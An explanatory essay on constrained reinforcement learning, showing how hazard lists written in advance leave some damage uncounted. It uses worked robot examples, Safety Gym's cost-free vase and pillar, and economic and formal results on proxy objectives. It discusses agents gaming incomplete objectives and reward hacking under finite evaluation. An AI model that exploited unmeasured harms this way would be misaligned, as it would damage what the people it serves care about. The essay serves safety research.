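# Harms Left Off the List of Hazards in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

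## How a list of hazards becomes a constraint

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts toward whatever scored well. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, which measures unsafe behavior, and sets a limit on its total. Researchers have applied it to simulated robots, driving software and language models. Very often, someone lists the hazards in advance, the second number rises whenever one of them occurs, and no other damage counts toward the limit. This leaves open what happens to things not on the list as the program learns to avoid the listed hazards.

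### Reward, cost and threshold

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes how the two interact. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, $s$, and chooses an action, $a$. For a cleaning robot, the state might include its own position, the furniture and the remaining dirt, and an action might be to roll forward or lower the brush. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, $r(s,a)$, a number that represents success at the task. The agent's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

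A cost function, $c(s,a)$, yields another number at each step, and that one stands for unsafe behavior. Reward and cost come together in the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Write the expected totals as

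$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over many runs of the policy. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

The designer picks the threshold $d$. (Many papers also shrink the weight of later steps by a discount factor, and some use several costs with a threshold each. Neither changes anything below.)

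Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, call this bound on expected total cost the most widely adopted approach in the field. They count a policy as safe when its cost per episode stays under 25. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same limit for Safety Gym, OpenAI's earlier robot benchmark, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost. So a robot that satisfies the constraint may still do something unsafe in 25 of every 1,000 steps.

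Subtracting a penalty from the reward may not keep an agent from causing harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collision with a 100-point penalty, which the agent may still choose if it expects more reward elsewhere. The designer can raise the penalty, but Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behavior, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything.

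Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how hard it is to guess the right penalties as conditions are added. Their agent had to reach a goal in a video-game arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding an empty energy tank 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each condition. With only the marker condition, many sizes worked. With the marker and lava conditions together, 2 of 49 combinations gave an agent that obeyed both and still did the task well. With all three, none of 343 did.

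### How the Lagrangian method sets the price

With a constraint, the designer sets the limit and an algorithm searches for the right penalty. This is usually done with the Lagrangian method, which alternates between adjusting the policy and adjusting a multiplier, $\lambda\ge 0$, the penalty per unit of cost.

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm averages the total cost per episode. This estimates $J_c(\pi)$.
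2. The algorithm compares the estimate with the threshold and moves the price, with a small step size $\alpha$: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$.
3. The agent improves its policy a little on the penalized reward $r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a)$, as if that were an ordinary reward.
4. The cycle starts again.

With a threshold of $d=25$ and a step size of $\alpha=0.01$, an average cost of 60 raises the multiplier by 0.35, and an average cost of 10 lowers it by 0.15, though never below zero. The multiplier therefore stops changing only when the average cost equals the threshold, or when the cost is below the threshold and the multiplier is zero. Kushwaha and colleagues set out conditions under which the best policy for the final multiplier also solves the original constrained problem, although that policy may have to choose among actions at random to meet the threshold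 exactly.

Real training runs are messier than this procedure. The implementation in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) updates the multiplier before the policy, as above, but uses a standard optimizer for step 2. The optimizer rescales the adjustment, so the first one is the same size however large the violation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the multiplier oscillates and overshoots, with constraint violations during training. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of this problem to timing. For a fixed policy, the ideal penalty is zero until the average cost passes the threshold, so the penalty can lag behind the policy.

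The method still works fairly well. Ray and colleagues found that, averaged over 18 Safety Gym environments, one Lagrangian agent exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6% as much as an unconstrained agent did, but earned about a quarter of the reward. Both results come from constraining the cost that the designers wrote down, and step 2 contains no safety information beyond that cost and its threshold.

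### The list, and the zero beside it

Nothing in the CMDP fixes what $c$ measures. An enumerated cost is a cost function that is positive only for events on a list written in advance. Call the events $E_1,\dots,E_m$. In the simplest form each one costs 1:

$$c(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[E_i \text{ occurs at } (s,a)],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Safety Gym uses indicators of this kind by default, for contact with a handful of object types, and so does much of its successor, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, built with a longer list. The newer benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues has five kinds of entry: hazards, speed, height, forbidden contact and boundaries. Some of its costs are graded, such as a height cost that grows as the robot rises further above a limit. A graded cost is just as enumerated,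 because it too is zero away from the listed events.

A household example shows how broad such a list can be. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to find and fetch objects by following written instructions. They assigned a cost to getting stuck or colliding in tight corners, hitting obstacles the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaging fragile items near the one it was handling, toppling precariously placed objects such as a knife on an edge, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation adds 1 to the total cost, and everything else adds 0. With the Lagrangian method, they cut the total cost by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method, and task success rose slightly. The reduction is impressive, but it covers only those five types of event, so leaving refrigerator doors open would not add to the cost.

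Let $x$ be an event that matters to the designer but isn't on the list. At a step where $x$ occurs and no listed event does, the cost is zero, so the penalty is $\lambda\cdot 0=0$ however large the multiplier $\lambda$ is. If $x$ coincides with a listed event, the penalty covers only the listed event. So $x$ contributes nothing to $J_c$ and can't push the multiplier up. Giving each listed event its own multiplier doesn't help, because $x$ still has none. Training can change how often $x$ occurs only through the reward, or through whatever the agent does differently to avoid the listed events.

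Designers know that lists leave things out, but they have decent reasons to write them anyway. A programmer can check a list by putting the simulator into a given state and seeing whether the cost function returns 1. Roy and colleagues show that with indicator costs, the average cost per step is the fraction of time the agent spends in the named behavior, so the designer can set the threshold as a rate ("in lava at most 1% of the time") with little or no tuning. People who know nothing about neural networks can also read a list and object to an entry or an omission. Ray and colleagues add that safety engineers already work by identifying hazards and keeping systems away from them, and that a rule against striking humans applies whatever the robot is building.

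They also address the objection that hand-written specifications fail, for example by omitting unsafe behaviors. They answer that constraints are compatible with cost functions learned from human data. This is a fair defense of constraints, but it doesn't fix the omissions in a hand-written list.

### Undetected, tolerated, unlisted

The standard illustration comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot may cause many other kinds of damage, such as shorting an electrical socket or damaging a wall. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds the examples of scratching furniture and bumping into people. Suppose a designer has put broken vases on the list of hazards, and the owner still comes home to damage. Any of three things could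 have gone wrong, and each calls for a different fix.

The robot may have broken a vase without being penalized because the vase fell behind the sofa and the camera missed it. This is an undetected event, which the list covers but the sensors failed to detect. Detection is a serious problem outside simulators, which track the position of every object. *ShieldVLA* (2026), a training method for robots that act on camera images and instructions, reports that the free-form judgments of vision-language models are too noisy and inconsistent to train on stably. Better sensors or labels would help here.

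An event is tolerated if the camera records the vase falling and the robot incurs the cost, but the constraint is still satisfied. This can also happen under an optimal policy. *ProSh* (2025) gives a toy CMDP with a threshold of 0.5 in which the best policy within the limit takes the costly action half the time. In the living room, with a cost of 1 per broken vase and a threshold of 0.5 per cleaning round, a robot that breaks a vase every second round satisfies the constraint. So does one that breaks nothing for nine rounds and five vases in the tenth, since the constraint applies to the average. The designer can lower the threshold, or require that no single step exceed a limit, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez class as an instantaneous constraint.

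The remaining possibility is that every vase is intact but the agent has done another kind of damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The example applies whether or not that vacuum was a learning agent. If a designer trained one with a cost function that counted only broken vases, the smearing would add no cost and might even earn reward for floor covered. This is unlisted harm, meaning damage that the designer would object to but the cost function does not count.

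A harm can be classified by applying the cost function, exactly as coded, to what actually happened. If the function returns a positive number but no cost was recorded for the robot, the harm was undetected. If the cost was recorded and the total stayed within the threshold, the harm was tolerated. If the function returns zero, the harm is unlisted. For example, a rule titled "fragile objects" that checks only for items tagged as fragile leaves an untagged drinking glass off the list. Perfect sensors and a threshold of zero would eliminate undetected and tolerated harms, at least for an agent that satisfies the constraint, but the robot would still spread feces over the carpet because that harm is unlisted.

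### What a penalty can do to unlisted harm

Unlisted harm can occur with or without a constraint, so the useful comparison is between two agents with the same task, one trained on the reward alone and the other trained with the enumerated cost as well. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_c$ be their respective policies. Let $u(s,a)$ measure some harm that the list omits, and let $J_u(\pi)$ be its expected total under policy $\pi$. Adding the cost changes the expected unlisted harm by $J_u(\pi_c)-J_u(\pi_0)$, which can be positive or negative.

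A positive difference means displacement, a rise in unlisted harm caused by penalizing a listed hazard. For example, a robot's shortest route might run down a hallway past a vase. Once hitting the vase is penalized, the robot goes through the study instead and drags a laptop off the desk by its cable.

A negative difference can come about in two ways. One is incidental protection, where unlisted harm falls because the behavior given up to avoid a listed hazard also caused that harm. Suppose the hallway also has a wool rug, which the robot used to soak with its wet brush. The robot now avoids the hallway because of the vase, so the rug stays dry. This protection depends on the rug's location, since avoiding the hallway would not protect a rug in the study.

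General caution would be much more valuable than incidental protection. It is learned avoidance that extends to harms the agent was never penalized for, as when a robot penalized only for breaking vases also avoids a glass lamp in a house with no vases. Rearranging the furniture distinguishes the two, since general caution would survive the move and incidental protection might not. Claiming that an agent has learned general caution also goes further than Ray and colleagues' conjecture that learned constraints carry over to new tasks. In their example, not striking a human, the hazard stays on the list and only the task changes.

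## A worked example of harm moving to an unlisted object

The same penalty can push harm onto an unlisted object or protect that object, and an example with a robot and three routes shows when each happens. The robot carries a tray from the kitchen to the front room. The designer has listed only one hazard, a patch of floor marked as a hazard zone, and assigns a cost of 1 to each step inside it.

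- Route A cuts through the zone. The robot earns a reward of 10 and takes four steps in the zone, for a listed cost of 4. No vase breaks.
- Route B squeezes past a shelf of vases. The reward is 9 and the listed cost is 0, but the robot does 3 units of damage to the vases.
- Route C goes round through the garden. The reward is 7 and nothing suffers.

The example counts one unit of vase damage as equal in harm to one step in the zone, so that the two harms can be added. Readers who weigh them differently can rescale the damage figure.

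### Only the zone on the list

Without a constraint, the robot always takes route A. It earns a reward of 10, the zone accounts for 4 units of harm, and no vases break.

Now set the threshold at $d=1$. Route A costs 4, so the robot can take it at most one time in four. For the rest, it can go past the vases or through the garden. Both have a listed cost of 0, so only the reward matters, and 9 beats 7. The averages are

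$$J_r=\tfrac14(10)+\tfrac34(9)=9.25,\qquad J_c=\tfrac14(4)=1,\qquad J_u=\tfrac34(3)=2.25.$$

The Lagrangian method reaches the same policy by adjusting a penalty multiplier $\lambda$. Route A is worth $10-4\lambda$ and route B is worth 9, so the robot prefers A when $\lambda$ is below 0.25 and B when it is above. It can alternate between them only at exactly 0.25, where they are worth the same. Route C is worth 7 for every $\lambda$, which is always less than route B, so no multiplier would send the robot through the garden.

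Mixtures like this one are common under a constraint. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites Feinberg and Rothblum's result that, for a broad class of these problems with $W$ constraints, some optimal solution picks at random, at the start, among $W+1$ deterministic policies. One constraint therefore calls for two policies. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states that the optimal policy needs randomness in at most as many states as there are constraints. A robot that couldn't randomize would have to go past the vases every time, for a reward of 9 and damage of 3.

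The constraint has moved harm to the vases, whose damage rose from 0 to 2.25, but it has also reduced total harm from 4 to 3.25. This reduction depends on how much the vases matter. If route B did $v$ units of damage instead of 3, total harm under the constraint would be $1+\tfrac34v$, which exceeds the original 4 exactly when $v>4$.

The break-even point doesn't depend on the threshold. For any $d$ between 0 and 4, the robot takes route A with probability $d/4$, and the change in total harm is

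$$d+\Big(1-\frac d4\Big)v-4=\Big(1-\frac d4\Big)(v-4).$$

A stricter limit reduces total harm if $v$ is below 4 and increases it if $v$ is above 4. With $v=6$, total harm is 4 with no constraint, 5.5 at $d=1$ and 6 at $d=0$. A designer who looked only at the zone cost would think the robot with $d=0$ was the safest, because its zone cost is zero.

### The same vases inside the zone

If the shelf is moved into the hazard zone, route A does the 3 units of damage and route B does none. The unconstrained robot still takes route A, and total harm is $4+3=7$. Under $d=1$ it again takes A a quarter of the time and B otherwise, so the listed cost is 1, vase damage is 0.75 and total harm is 1.75. The constraint has reduced both harms, protecting the vases incidentally.

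The reward is 9.25, the listed cost is 1 and the multiplier settles at 0.25 in both houses. A designer would normally monitor these numbers during training, but someone has to look at the vases to find out which house the robot is in.

The general condition follows from the averages. Suppose the constrained agent picks policy $\pi_1$ with probability $q$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, and the unconstrained agent uses $\pi_0$. Then

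$$J_u(\pi_c)-J_u(\pi_0)=q\,[J_u(\pi_1)-J_u(\pi_0)]+(1-q)\,[J_u(\pi_2)-J_u(\pi_0)].$$

In the example, $\pi_1$ is the same as $\pi_0$ (route A), so the first bracket is zero. Unlisted harm rises if the best remaining policies, meaning those with the highest reward minus priced cost, do more of it than the policy the agent gives up, and falls if they do less. Total harm rises only if the extra unlisted harm also outweighs the drop in listed cost. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument addresses the separate question of whether the best remaining option tends to resemble the forbidden one.

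### Putting the vases on the list

If the shelf is back on route B and the designer assigns a cost to both harms, still with $d=1$, route A costs 4, route B costs 3 and route C, through the garden, costs 0. Compared with the garden, route A earns 3 extra reward for 4 units of cost, or 0.75 per unit, and route B earns 2 extra for 3 units, or about 0.67. The robot therefore takes route A a quarter of the time, which uses its whole allowance, and otherwise goes through the garden. The reward is $\tfrac14(10)+\tfrac34(7)=7.75$ and the multiplier rises to 0.75. Compared with a list containing only the zone, the complete list lowers reward by 1.5 and total harm from 3.25 to 1.

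With a separate limit of 1 on each harm, the robot would mix all three routes, as the $W+1$ rule allows. It would cross the zone a quarter of the time, pass the vases a third of the time and use the garden for the rest. It would earn about 8.42 and cause 2 units of harm.

A list can also name every harm but weight them badly. Suppose the designer keeps the joint limit but counts vase damage at a third of its real size. Route B then counts as 1, exactly the limit, and the robot takes it every time. Vase damage is 3, up from 2.25 when the vases weren't on the list. Each trip past the shelf now uses up the allowance that previously let the robot cross the zone.

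| Charged harms | Where the vases are | Routes taken | Reward | Zone cost | Vase damage | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Route B | A always | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Zone | Route B | A ¼, B ¾ | 9.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| None | Inside the zone | A always | 10 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Zone | Inside the zone | A ¼, B ¾ | 9.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Zone and vases, joint limit | Route B | A ¼, C ¾ | 7.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
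| Zone and vases, separate limits | Route B | A ¼, B ⅓, C 5⁄12 | 8.42 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Zone in full, vases at a third | Route B | B always | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider an agent whose goal rises with every attribute that people care about, but which may trade those attributes off at different rates than people would. They prove that if the set of possible worlds is bounded, then for any world where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some goal of this kind leads the agent there. In their example, a restaurant's agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may end up sacrificing satisfaction completely. They prove only that such goals exist and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

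### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

In the three-route house, what happens to the vases depends on the floor plan. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world in which there is always something to gain by neglecting whatever the objective leaves out.

In the model, a state $s$ of the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. A state is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. Improving any attribute therefore uses up part of a shared budget, and letting one deteriorate frees some of it. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The person gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the budget allows,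 an assumption called complete optimization.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed budget to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

That outcome might still be acceptable if the floors are high, but the second theorem covers the case where it isn't. For any level of utility, however low, complete optimization will eventually push the person's utility below it if one of the missing attributes has a low enough floor. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this condition means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible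 or undesirable.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose none of the four can go below zero and the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. The best possible allocation is 5 of each, for a utility of 20. The system instead ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality and nothing for diversity or well-being, for a utility of 14.1. If it starts with 4 of each, for a utility of 16, utility can rise at first because the budget isn't used up, but it ends lower than it started.

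The theorem applies to safety lists if the proxy includes reward and the hazard zone but omits the vases. A cost limit differs slightly from the theorem's proxy, because an agent already under the limit gains nothing by lowering its cost further. The argument for the first theorem still works, because the robot can use whatever resources it frees by neglecting the vases to earn more reward.

However, this result doesn't establish displacement, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the final state with the initial state or a fixed level of utility, not with what an unpenalized agent would have done. Their first theorem covers both penalized and unpenalized agents. If the state converges under each, the vases end at their minimum value whether or not the zone is on the list. The penalty then can't increase the final damage to the vases, because the robot would have broken them all without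 it. Displacement requires an agent that would otherwise have left something intact, either because it has few options or because it stops short of the optimum.

Their assumptions fail in several ways that matter for real agents. If the vases are inside the hazard zone, the robot can't break them to gain reward without also entering the zone, which counts against its constraint, so neglecting an unlisted object doesn't free up anything for the listed ones. Some harms are also limited, since a house with three vases can lose only three.

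Complete optimization is also a strong assumption. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a related theorem that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless its proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. The paper also contains a converse for agents with finitely many policies and outcomes. If such an agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, some proxy carrying only modest information still leads to better results than the status quo. Most trained robots seem closer to this second case.

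Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two further exceptions. In the first, the robot must hold every attribute missing from the proxy at its starting value, and a suitable proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can reach. They concede that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of things unchanged. In the second, the person replaces the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if each new proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of budget, the robot wastes nothing, and it moves slowly enough for the person to react. Without the no-waste condition, switching the robot off immediately gives the best worst-case guarantee.

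*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximizing a proxy does harm. Cross and colleagues report that Neth, a philosopher, criticizes the theorem because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that omit attributes altogether. A proxy can also include every attribute but measure them crudely, as when the vases are counted at a third of their price. But for hand-written lists of hazards, omission is the relevant case.

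### Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model

Economists worked on a similar problem decades earlier, with employees in place of robots. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares contract design to reward design, since in both the designer has to turn what they want into terms that can be implemented, and some of what they want is lost in the process. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer (the principal) should pay a worker (the agent) who has several duties when the employer can measure only some of them.

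Their running example is a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, $t_1$, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, $t_2$, which nothing measures. Effort has a private cost to the teacher, $C(t_1,t_2)$, and benefits the school by $B(t_1,t_2)$. The teacher's pay rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance, which also contains random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the teacher dislikes risk to a degree $r$. If the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate for the school is

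$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

Subscripts denote derivatives, so $B_1$ is the marginal value of effort on basic skills and $C_{12}$ describes how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of effort on the other. The denominator reflects the cost of making the teacher bear risk. Each additional unit of basic-skills teaching changes higher-order teaching by $-C_{12}/C_{22}$, and the numerator includes the value of that change to the school.

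If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and rewarding one draws effort away from the other. If it is negative, they are complements, and the incentive also benefits the unmeasured task. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) discusses this model alongside Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's and uses the same distinction. Suppose each additional hour on basic skills takes half an hour from higher-order thinking. If the two are equally valuable, this loss halves the numerator. If higher-order thinking is more than twice as valuable, the best rate is negative.

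This is close to the condition in the three-route example, where a shelf on route B makes zone avoidance and vase safety substitutes and a shelf inside the zone makes them complements. The remedy is similar too, since for $v>4$ total harm is lowest with no constraint. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home contractor whose timeliness is measurable but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. They show that the homeowner should pay a fixed wage with no bonus for timeliness, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

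That result assumes that effort on the two activities is interchangeable, so a bonus for one draws all effort to it; that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part; and that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and is willing to divide it as the homeowner prefers. The last assumption is the weakest for a learning agent, which has no inclination to spare the vases apart from its reward. Removing the penalty on the zone protects them only if the route with the highest reward happens to avoid them.

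The employer in this model also uses information that the Lagrangian method does not. Holmstrom and Milgrom's rate depends on $B_2$, the value of the unmeasured task, and on how much effort will move between tasks. The multiplier, by contrast, settles at 0.25 whether the shelf holds cheap glassware or heirlooms.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They prove that an agent with a fixed budget of effort will put too little effort, or at most the right amount, into any aspect of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover, and they describe this as inevitable under any finite evaluation. In their basic model, each aspect improves only through effort spent on it, so the aspects compete for effort. They allow that effort on one aspect may also improve a related, uncovered one, but argue that this reduces the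 shortfall without eliminating it. Even if so, the shortfall is relative to an ideal agent. With the vases inside the zone, the robot does 0.75 units more damage than the ideal, but still far less than it would with no penalty.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered prohibitions, which are closer to a list of hazards than pay is. An employer may find it easier to ban personal phone calls than to limit them to 2% of working hours. They show that bans should be more common where performance is hard to measure. In their model, the worker's total hours stay the same, and every hour taken from a forbidden activity goes to the employer's task, because they assume that the employer has only one task and that no permitted activity does the employer any other harm. But when a robot is banned from the zone, its next-best route may run past the vases.

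## How Safety Gym charges for named objects and leaves others free

Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray and colleagues published in November 2019, has a robot much like the one in the three-route house. The robot does a simple task among obstacles in a simulated arena and incurs a cost for hitting or entering some of them. In a third of the environments that have a cost function, the arena also contains an object that the robot can hit without incurring a cost. Safety Gym's tasks are still used in its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which Tomilin and colleagues call the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous controls.

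### Robots, tasks and switches

Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and another for driving. Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can attempt three tasks: reach a series of marked spots (Goal), press whichever button lights up (Button), or push a box to a series of marked spots (Push). The robot earns reward for each success and for progress toward it. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot can't memorize a safe path.

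Five kinds of element in Safety Gym can carry a cost. Hazards are circles on the floor that a robot can drive through. Vases are small, light blocks that represent fragile objects. Pillars are rigid and don't move. Buttons incur a cost when the robot presses the wrong one. Gremlins are moving objects that the robot has to avoid.

Anyone who builds an environment can add as many objects of each kind as they like and choose which kinds the robot incurs a cost for. They make this choice in *engine.py*, the file that assembles the arenas, using five on-off switches, one per kind, all off by default. In this benchmark, the list of hazards from the earlier sections is the set of kinds whose switches are on. The file also allows walls, which have no switch. A comment in the code describes them as barriers "not associated with any constraint".

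Ray and colleagues combine all kinds of unsafe events into one constraint, where a step has a cost of 1 if any of them occurs. This differs from the simplest enumerated cost, which sums the indicators. A robot that stands in a hazard while leaning on a vase therefore incurs a cost of 1 for that step, not 2, even when vases are on the list.

By default, a robot in Safety Gym incurs a cost of 1 for each step it touches a vase, plus 1 for each meter per second the vase is moving, with the total capped at 1 per step. A third setting adds a cost for how far the vase ends up from where it started, but its default is zero. So a robot that rests gently against a vase for 50 steps incurs a cost of 50, while one that knocks it across the room in three steps incurs about 3, even though a homeowner would probably mind the second more.

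### The free vase and the free pillar

Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. The nine level-0 environments are for debugging, which leaves 18 with a constraint. Among the five kinds of element, this is what the robot encounters in those 18:

| Task and level | Adds to the cost | Present but free |
|---|---|---|
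| Goal, level 1 | Hazards | One vase |
| Goal, level 2 | More hazards, and vases | Nothing |
| Button, levels 1 and 2 | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | Nothing |
| Push, level 1 | Hazards | One pillar |
| Push, level 2 | More hazards, and pillars | Nothing |

In describing both level-1 exceptions, Ray and colleagues write of the free object that "the agent is not penalized for hitting it". Each exception comes with three robots, so together they make up 6 of the 18 environments. They also make up four of the six environments that Ray and colleagues recommend to researchers with little computing power. Those four are Goal level 1 for all three robots and Push level 1 for Point. Only the Push environment contains a pillar, and the robot is not penalized for hitting it, so a researcher who uses only the set of six never trains a robot to avoid pillars.

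Ray and colleagues give no reason for leaving these objects off the list, but they did so deliberately, since they state it openly and list the same objects one level up. The omission still matches the definition of unlisted harm. A vase in this benchmark represents something fragile, and the designers elsewhere call hitting one unsafe, but in Goal level 1 the cost function returns zero for it.

The pillar is a weaker example because the reward already discourages hitting it to some extent. A robot that drives into a solid pillar stops making progress and loses reward, but it can shove a light vase aside with little delay, so the reward hardly protects the vase.

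Even a cautious robot can't avoid a vase it can't sense, so it matters whether objects that carry no cost show up in its sensors. In the code, separate settings control whether the robot senses an object and whether the object carries a cost, and a designer can turn on either one alone. OpenAI's instructions, as copied at Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, give the example of a car that pushes a box among four hazards and four vases. The car senses both, but only the hazards carry a cost.

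The documentation for Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* environments, which inherit the 2019 tasks, shows that the level-1 robot senses vases even though hitting one adds no cost. The robot has 16 readings each for the goal, hazards and vases, and each reading reports how close the nearest object of that kind is in one direction. A third of these readings therefore describe an object whose cost the page lists as "nothing". In the *Push* environments, 16 of 64 readings are for the pillar, which is also cost-free. For the 2019 version, the evidence is indirect. Ray and colleagues suggest studying how robots adapt by training them at level 1 and moving them to level 2, without changing either environment. A neural network needs inputs of the same format at both levels, so the level-1 robot very likely senses its cost-free vase too.

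If the robot's readings include the vase, the robot has all the information it needs to avoid the vase but no cost that would make it do so. The design also makes it hard for the robot to extend its caution about hazards to vases. It senses the two through separate sets of readings, so nothing in the input marks a vase as hazard-like. The network can learn what the vase readings mean only from how they relate to later reward and later listed cost. The Lagrangian method also doesn't treat the missing cost as evidence for or against the designer wanting vases avoided.

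### What the baseline scores measure

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments, with three training runs each. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add an adjustable multiplier to them. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead calculates the penalty afresh at every update. The scores are relative to PPO in the same environment. A return of 0.5 means half of PPO's reward. The violation score is

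$$\bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d},$$

with a safeguard against dividing by zero. If PPO averages a cost of 60 per episode and the limit is 25, an agent that averages 26 scores 1/35, or about 0.03.

| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Return, level 1 | Violation, level 1 | Return, level 2 | Violation, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
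| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.354 | 0.034 | 0.126 | 0.019 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.127 | 1.225 | 1.061 | 1.04 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.509 | 0.024 | 0.153 | 0.013 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.946 | 0.757 | 0.621 | 0.428 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly satisfy the limit but lose most of the reward. CPO keeps most of the reward, but its overshoot of the limit is more than half of PPO's, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. These results are clear enough as a comparison of the algorithms on the listed cost.

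None of these numbers measures what happens to the vase. The violation score and the average cost over training include only what the cost function counts, and the return includes only task success. Under the rules Ray and colleagues propose for ranking agents, one that meets the limit beats one that doesn't. Between two that meet it, the better one has more reward or a lower training cost without being worse on the other. So if two robots meet the limit in Goal level 1 with equal training cost, and one reaches an extra goal per episode by pushing through the vase, that robot ranks higher.

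Comparing the two levels doesn't isolate the effect of protecting vases and pillars either. PPO-Lagrangian's return falls from 0.354 at level 1 to 0.126 at level 2, but level 2 also has more hazards, so some of the drop may come from the more crowded floor.

A researcher could directly measure the difference $J_u(\pi_c)-J_u(\pi_0)$ from the first section with little work. The environment reports the cost for each kind of element separately, so the researcher could train robots in Goal level 1 with the vase cost turned off, some with the hazard constraint and some without, then turn the vase cost on for a test run. The difference is the vase cost of the constrained robots minus that of the unconstrained ones.

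The result could go either way, because a robot can avoid hazards without driving less. In one episode of Tomilin and colleagues' own Goal task, an unconstrained robot cuts straight through the hazards and reaches 33 goals. Another robot, trained with a method that switches between raising reward and lowering cost, goes around most of the hazards and reaches 31.

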